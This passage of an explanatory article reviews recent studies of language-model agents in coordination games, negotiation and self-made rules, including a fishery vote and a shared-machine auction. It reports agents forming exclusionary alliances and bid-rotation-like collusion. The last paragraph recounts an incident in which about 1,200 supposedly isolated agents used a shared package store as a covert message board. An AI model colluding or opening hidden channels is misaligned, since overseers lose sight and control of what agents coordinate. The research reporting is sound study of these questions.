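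A model can score highly without finding a fair solution. The combined payoff is 5 at either site, so two copies of a model would get a perfect score if they always chose the site that is better for player 1. That habit might also fail when the two players are different models.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including two versions of the battle of the sexes. Coordination rates varied less across models (62% to 85%) than cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma (1.5% to 71.5%). But the coordination figure pools six games, including matching pennies, where only one player wants to match, so it is little evidence of how models handle the towns' problem. The nine most advanced models also played only against fixed strategies, not against each other.

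### Letting the models talk

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) tested how communication affects play in the battle of the sexes. The effect varied with the model and the language used. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 often did slightly better without communication, especially in one-shot games. The researchers ran fewer trials of this game to save money, so small differences may be due to chance.

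Talk had a much clearer effect in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, a study of four small models by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026). One of its four games was Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, though it didn't include the battle of the sexes. Without talk, nearly all pairs of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, changed their actions in every round of Snowdrift. In 88% of those pairs, both players gave way in one round and both held firm in the next. This is much like the trap in which two towns keep failing to match because each copies the other's last choice.

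When each model could send one sentence before every round, the share of moves that changed from the player's previous round fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged across all four games. Pairs also settled more often on the action that is best for both if both choose it, which in Snowdrift is giving way. These gains may not carry over to the bridge game, which has no such action because two towns that both give way build at different sites.

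In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models that could bargain at length negotiated as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreements easily but often left gains unclaimed. Claude came close to the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only 8.5% and 8.1% of cases, respectively, ended in deals that were also reasonably even. The study judged evenness by the product of the two sides' gains, as in Nash's solution, and its test was lenient enough to accept a split of 72 to 28.

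### Agents that make their own rules

Some experiments let agents choose rules as well as actions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a fishery that will collapse if they catch too much. They discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws can punish large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. The researchers had given them a procedure for choosing rules, but they still couldn't agree on who should make the sacrifice.

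*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom to invent rules. Five coding agents each had a programming task and a deadline but shared one machine that only one could use at a time. Before each turn on the machine, the agents requested a position in the schedule and an amount of time, bid for them from a budget of credits, and could send private messages. Each agent then submitted a proposed schedule as a ballot, and a program combined the ballots. The researchers told the agents to decide mainly by the bids but gave them no other rules for dividing the time.

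Some agents made their own rules. One proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, as "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination". Another agent later applied it as the group's established tie-break. The first agent had picked a rule that stood out, and the second followed precedent, much as Lewis describes. But such a rule always favours the agent with the lowest number, so agents that know their numbers have a reason to disagree about it.

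The table shows the share of negotiation rounds in which agents proposed rules for later rounds, exchanged favours, or formed alliances that excluded other agents. A dash means the researchers recorded none.

| Model | Proposed rules | Exchanged favours | Shut others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 19% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5% | 18% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 5% | 21% | 6% |
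| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 4% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – |

GLM-5.3 exchanged favours in 18% of rounds when it could remember earlier rounds, and never when it couldn't. Agents with memory sometimes gave up a better slot to keep a promise, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". But some of these favour-trading relationships later broke down into bidding wars.

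Three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna itself, classified the behaviour in these figures, so small differences between models may not be reliable. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the agents' rules helped the group finish more work. The arrangements could defeat the purpose of the auction, since two bidders who take turns winning are doing what competition authorities call bid rotation.

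Agents have also invented such rules outside planned experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they managed shared files with words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.
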